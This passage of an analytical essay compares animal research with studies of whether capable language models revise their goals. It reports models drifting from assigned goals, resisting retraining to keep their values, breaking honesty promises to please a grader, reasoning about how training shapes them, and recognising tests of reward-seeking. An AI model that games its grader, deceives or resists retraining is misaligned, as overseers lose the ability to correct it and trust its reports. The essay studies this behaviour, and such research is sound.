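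Goal integrity would predict this trend, which is the most direct evidence that more capable models hold their values more firmly. But a small model's choices are noisy, so the values estimated from them are noisy too. With noisy estimates, there would be little connection between how severe a reversal of the model's values is and how much the model dislikes it, even if it disliked change as much as a larger model does. So the trend may partly reflect clearer preferences rather than stronger resistance. The choices were also hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

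More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text, so the similarity may not be evidence that intelligent agents reason their way to the same values.

### A challenge to the trend

A later study casts doubt on the link between size and coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For an outcome about press freedom, say, the versions might run from heavy censorship to complete independence. Each version then competed against the same 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models met this standard across all seven versions:

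| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Among the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle one did best, and reasoning helped more than size. GLM-4.5, however, did worse with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

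The test is harsh, since a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But it also passes a model that always picks the press-freedom statement, however bad the version, because that model's choices never move in the wrong direction. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but, with reasoning on, was also the model whose choices least often showed a reliable upward trend.

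Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. This training also makes the models related, so they don't count as independent cases.

Stable answers may not come from settled values. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that larger models made more stable and more risk-neutral choices between risky options. A model that calculates the average payoff each time will keep giving the same answer without having any lasting attitude to risk.

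### Drifting from an assigned goal

Other experiments give a model a goal and track its behaviour over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. A model was instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. A drift score of 0 meant that the model invested as it did without such pressure, and 1 was the maximum drift.

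The effect of capability depended on the set-up. When the instructions simply gave profit as the goal, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further (above 0.9) than the two weaker ones (0.5 to 0.6). Perhaps the stronger models responded more to the emails and treated the brief instruction as leaving room for other concerns. Adding to the instructions that profit was the "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

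In another version, the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The models seemed to be partly copying their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced a model's earlier actions with meaningless text, it drifted more as the amount of such text increased, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. If copying is the cause, drift is more like a rat's habit of pressing a lever than a decision to change goals.

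In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But many did drift when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Some identified the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong stocks. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 reliably recovered in this test.

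In one version, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit when it answered directly, but usually switched when it reasoned first. It seems more likely that it hadn't registered the new instructions or was carrying on as before than that it was strongly committed to profit, though the direct answers alone could suggest such a commitment.

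The models that switched hadn't necessarily revised a final goal either. If a model's underlying goal is to follow its instructions, pursuing profit and cutting emissions are both means to that end. Menon and colleagues measured how well models kept to an assigned goal, which may reveal little about what goals they would keep without an assignment.

Drift also occurs outside the simulation. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), the character a model presents to users still shifts over long conversations and long tasks.

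### Changes made by developers

Retraining can change a model's preferences, however well it can argue for the old ones. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose imaginary members were based on US census data. The model's political bias decreased, including in situations outside the training. The developers had reasons for this change, but it didn't require the model to have any, so it wasn't reflective goal revision.

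Some models have acted to keep their existing values when told that they would be retrained, in line with goal integrity.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The experiment that comes closest to testing revision after reflection is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). It gave six models control of their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. The prompt began empty. A model could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, adopt it, or declare that no further change was needed. Each model had nine runs. In some runs the task was to become "better", in others to become happier, and in the rest the model could do as it liked.

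| Model | Drafts it rejected | Runs in which it chose to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.8% | 2 of 9 |
| Grok 4 | 18.1% | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8% | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 1 of 9 |

Most of these models came out within a few months of each other, so the large differences in when they stopped probably have more to do with how their developers trained them than with capability.

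All six kept returning to the same values, especially honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one run, GPT-4o went through 101 versions and still had these values at the end, although it kept rewording the text around them. Its changes made no detectable difference to its behaviour. Stroganov had a judge compare answers from old and new versions of the prompt without knowing which was which, and in 20 comparisons for GPT-4o the judge never reliably preferred either. GPT-5.1's new versions did worse than the old ones in eight comparisons and better in three.

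GPT-4o revised constantly without much reflection. It praised each new version as a significant advance when it had mostly replaced one adjective with another. The Claude models questioned their drafts more and changed them less as a result. If careful self-examination usually ends in keeping what one has, more reflective models could well revise their values less often.

The stability of the values shows little, though, because the models started with a blank page and wrote down values they had presumably learned in training, so they had no flawed goal to reject. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said about values, which may differ from how the models would act.

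In a better test, researchers would train several copies of a model to pursue a harmless but pointless aim, such as using the word "violet" in every reply. They would then show some copies evidence that the aim came from a clerical error, and show the others equally striking but unrelated evidence. The copies could choose whether to keep the aim, with no instruction to improve and no reward for either choice. If only the first group gave up the aim, and more capable models did so more often, that would be evidence for the proposed link. A sceptic could still reply that the model was only trying to do what its developers really wanted.

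### Self-monitoring without goal revision

Three models took part in both Ackerman's games and the original trading simulation, which allows a rough comparison of self-monitoring with drift. The evidence that self-monitoring limits drift is mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only one to improve its team's score in the Delegate Game, also drifted least when it had to return to its original goal. But GPT-4o mini drifted most, even though it passed every check in the Second Chance Game. GPT-4o passed the same checks, and its drift fell between the other two. Being able to anticipate its own answers evidently didn't prevent a model from drifting, though three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

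Newer models have tended to be somewhat better than older ones at monitoring their uncertainty, and to stray less from their assigned goals in the trading simulation. If every change of behaviour counted as goal revision, these results would mean that goal revision is becoming rarer as capability grows.

Researchers can separate the two traits more clearly by studying reasoning before answering, because they can turn it on and off in a single model. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' preferences more coherent and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt its new goal. Yet Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging whether those answers were right.

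## What carries over from animals to trained systems

A pattern found in animals applies to AI systems only if the same cause is present in both. Language models are closely tied to humans because they learn from human writing, but they have almost no tie to other species. They also differ from every animal in how they acquire goals, and these differences don't all support the same conclusion about whether a pattern carries over.

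### Genomes and parameters

Natural selection acts on genomes. A genome builds a brain, which then learns many of its particular wants in one lifetime. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it works directly on whatever the model pursues. Evolution could not directly remove a couple's interest in contraception, but a developer who dislikes what a model pursues can keep training it until its behaviour changes. A model therefore has less room than a person to depart from what it was shaped to do. Most models' parameters also stay fixed during use, so a goal that a model gave up in one conversation would usually return in the next.

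Training can still look a lot like selection. Developers can run many copies of a model and keep the ones whose actions earn rewards, and customers tend to give the next job to the copy that finished the last one, as *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out.

The two processes share some mathematics too. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automatic one) scores a model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that one can read off the answers themselves, it comes down to

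change in the average trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers question the model's assigned goal, and an update makes each of them 10% more likely. Their share rises to 22%, and the covariance is 0.02. If no answers question the goal, the covariance is zero and this kind of training can't make such answers more common.

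Soubki and colleagues first tried this on a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. An unrewarded trait spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when it tended to accompany poor ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The equation closely tracked changes in how strongly incorrect suggestions swayed the model. A close fit is expected, because the equation is true by definition. It also needs the model's probabilities after the update, so it can only account for a change after it has happened.

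Training raises capability because competent answers earn more reward. It would make models more likely to revise their goals only if answers that did so also tended to earn more, and a grader that scores an assigned task will normally give no reward to an answer that abandons the task. Ordinary training should therefore make models more capable and, if anything, less inclined to reconsider what they are doing. Developers could reverse the second effect by rewarding models for noticing that a task is misguided.

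### Drives, text and the developer's choice

Animals cannot choose to stop feeling hunger or cold, which limits how far they can revise their goals. A model has no bodily drives to restore a goal it has rejected, so if it ever did reject one, it might do so more completely than a person could. But conflicting drives may be what leads people to question their goals. A model's dispositions, which come from text and reward, can also conflict, for instance when a developer has rewarded both kindness and honesty and a user wants praise for a bad poem. It is unclear whether lacking bodily drives makes a model more or less able to revise its goals overall.

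A model's account of revising its goals is weak evidence that it did so, because the model can draw on human writing to describe giving up an ambition it never had. More capable models write better accounts, so a researcher who scored them for depth of reflection would find that scores rose with capability even if no model had ever changed what it pursued. Experiments on ravens don't have this problem, because ravens don't learn from human writing.

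On the other hand, the same writing might teach a model to question its goals, as well as to talk about doing so. People seem to learn how to question what they want partly from each other, and a model has access to more examples of this than anyone could read. This also means that the model has some of the habit before reinforcement learning starts, so rewards can strengthen it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests how much this matters by varying how often a base model, the version before reinforcement learning, already shows a behaviour. In one case, the base model learned to produce a chosen quotation 20% of the time. What reinforcement learning could bring out depended on that starting rate.

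If models do learn to revise their goals from human writing, though, the ability comes from the writing rather than from their general capability. An equally capable system trained only on protein structures and games of Go would lack that ability. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models have metacognition or mimic it. They note that papers in the field often use "metacognition" for any revision of an answer, which makes the question harder to settle.

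Developers can also decide how readily a system's goals should change. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to instil traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. GPT-OSS-20B improved on a broad range of tests, but the results for other models were much weaker. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Developers' control is evidently imperfect, and a corrigible model lets somebody else revise its goals, which is different from finding fault with those goals itself.

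Still, this difference probably weakens the comparative argument most. Even if capability naturally tended to bring goal revision, a company that wanted a predictable product could train against it, and another could train for it. Two equally capable models might then differ more from each other in goal revision than either does from a much weaker model.

### Siding with the grader

Two results from 2026 show how training shapes what a model pursues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's model o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was pursuing what its users and developers intended or whatever its grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so they separated them like this:

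1. Take two copies of the same checkpoint.
2. Train one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other on documents that reverse these preferences.
3. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.
4. Compare how often they break it.

Simply stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

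An earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests in which the authorities disagreed over matters such as single or double quotation marks, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over the run.

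Something specific to graders seems to have grown over the run, because the model's responses changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers. If later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, those responses would probably have changed more.

The result seems closer to the case of the raven that comes to value a tool because the tool has kept leading to food. Nothing in it suggests that the model examined the intended goal and found reason against it. The later checkpoints were presumably more capable, so the result could support the comparative argument if every change of goal counted as revision. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal, so the model's final goal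 might have changed, or the model might only have learned a new means.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blogger, vigji (2026), tried the same method on a second lineage, Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect. Even so, the trend appeared in one run and not in the other, which is weak evidence for any claim about how capability affects goals.

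### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The second result is theoretical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

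Suppose a developer has 1,000 updates to use. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there, or reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. If the developer spreads the updates evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce each local trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce reward-seeking. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

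Varied training is also a plausible way to make a model generally capable. It could therefore raise both capability and reward-seeking, much as an unpredictable food supply might favour two separate traits in a monkey. The two would then be correlated across models, but the correlation would not show that capability had changed the models' goals.

Varied training environments would strengthen a model's ability to reflect on and revise its goals only if doing so earned reward in many of them. Working out which goal a grader rewards does earn reward across environments, but asking whether that goal is worth pursuing usually doesn't, unless graders reward that too. So this framework gives some reason to expect capable models to adapt well to their graders, and little reason to expect them to question their own goals.

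Neither result covers a model that reasons about its training and acts on its conclusions, though there are early signs of this. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a few transcripts in which GLM-5.3 reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. The model appeared to be protecting the goals it believed its developers intended. This is an example of goal integrity, since the model's reflection worked to keep its goals as they were.

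### Family trees of language models

Shared ancestry is also a problem for nearly all these comparisons. Developers usually train an existing base model further or reuse the same data, and that alone makes the resulting models resemble each other.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to measure the resemblance. A prompt plays the part of a gene, and the ways a model continues it are the gene's variants. They cut off lines of text from mathematics or computer code partway through, had each model continue them many times, and compared how often two models gave the same continuation:

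similarity = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²)

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two models' probabilities for a given continuation, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose the only prompt is "The soup was too". One model finishes it with "hot" 80% of the time and "salty" 20%, and the other does the reverse. Their similarity is 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47, where 1 would mean identical probabilities.

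The method recovered most of the known families among 111 open and 45 closed models. It also correctly reconstructed the relations among five models descended from Mistral 7B. Some models from different companies appeared close together, apparently because they were trained on versions of the same collection of web pages.

Similarity also predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues fitted their predictions on all families but one, then tested them on the family left out. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average and accounted for about 48% of the variation. The method measures how alike two models' outputs are, whatever the reason. Two unrelated models that are both good at mathematics will tend to continue a proof in the same way, so the result does not show that ancestry explains half of capability.

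A model may also inherit traits from models that are not its ancestors, by learning from their answers or judgements. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hidden traits can pass from a judge model to a model that trains on its scores. Two models with no parameters in common could therefore share a quirk because the same judge graded both. A correction such as independent contrasts, which needs a branching tree, would not account for this.

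The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose a study has 100 models, ten from each of ten families, and that two models from one family correlate at 0.7 both in capability and in how readily they revise their goals. A standard correction for such clusters gives

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 18

The study provides about as much evidence as 18 unrelated models would. With that many models, a correlation between capability and goal revision would have to be about 0.47 to count as statistically significant, compared with 0.20 for 100 independent models.

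### One score for many benchmarks

Shared ancestry also makes capability harder to measure. Researchers often combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, as psychologists do with the general factor in people. If each pair of six benchmarks correlated at 0.8 across models, a single factor would explain (1 + 5 × 0.8) / 6, or 83%, of the variation, far more than it does in people or robins.

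Such a factor could reflect a company's resources rather than a single underlying ability that helps a model with everything. A company with more money buys more computing power, more data and better engineers, and all its scores go up together. Similarly, a rich school may have both a good orchestra and a good football team without there being a general school ability. Including several models from the same family makes the factor look stronger still, much as Felsenstein's two groups of species made unrelated traits seem linked. With ten variants of a strong base model and ten of a weak one, the two groups would differ on every benchmark, so all the benchmarks would correlate highly.

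The second reading is the bigger problem for the comparative argument. If the general factor mostly reflects how much a developer spent, a link between the factor and goal revision could be a link between spending and goal revision. Researchers could run a better test within a model family by giving copies of one base model different amounts or kinds of training. Developers can branch a model this way as often as their budget allows, whereas biologists can't rerun the split between chimpanzees and bonobos.

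### Methods worth borrowing

The methods of animal research, such as its insistence on controls, carry over much better than its findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Heyes and Dickinson that to identify the mental state behind an action, one must know what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in specific ways. Højmark's pairs of documents make this comparison possible for a model, and more cleanly than is possible with a chimpanzee, because the two copies of the model are identical until they are given the documents.

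The distinction between first-order and second-order explanations also carries over. A chimpanzee that abandons a box after seeing a stone may be thinking only about the stone. Likewise, a model that drops a goal may have learned only that graders penalize that goal. Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that does what its developers wanted, but for the wrong reason. It could cheat on a programming task but refrains because a grader would probably catch it.

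Animal researchers have also learned not to assume that the simpler explanation is true until someone disproves it. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a statistical null hypothesis gets its special status from the design of an experiment, and "it's only association" has no such status. The claim that a language model is only imitating deserves no more deference. In both cases, each explanation has to predict something that the other doesn't.

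Testing several lineages may be the most useful habit to carry over from animal research, as the disagreement between o3 and Olmo suggests. For models, separate lineages would mean different base models, data and judges, not just different companies. Model research also needs a control that animal research doesn't, because some models recognize a test of reward-seeking and give the answer they expect the testers to want.

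### How much the animal pattern is worth

Even if all of this is true, the animal pattern still seems to count for something. If capability brought revision, we would expect the most capable species to be the one that revises its goals on reflection. The human case should therefore make us a little more confident that capability brings revision, and we can roughly guess how much.

Suppose that before looking at animals, someone gives a 20% chance to the idea that capability alone makes trained systems revise their goals more. The effect of the animal pattern depends on two judgements:

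- How surprising the pattern would be without a law in animals. With a law, give it a 90% chance. Without one, 50% seems fair, because language or shared norms could have made humans both more capable and more reflective.
- How closely animals and machines go together. If the link holds in trained systems, give it an 80% chance of holding in animals too. If it doesn't hold in trained systems, give it 50%.

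The pattern then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the link holds in trained systems, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.17, which raises the 20% to roughly 23%.

These inputs are guesses, and more generous ones give a bigger effect. Someone who thinks the pattern had only a 10% chance of appearing without a law, and that a law in animals has a 20% chance if the link fails in machines, would end up at about 42%. But the 10% figure requires believing that language and norms are unlikely explanations of the human case, and the 20% figure requires setting aside most of the differences between evolution and training.

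An experiment on models could easily matter more. If such an experiment had an 80% chance of a positive result when the link holds and a 20% chance when it doesn't, a positive result would raise the 23% to about 54%, and a negative one would lower it to about 7%.
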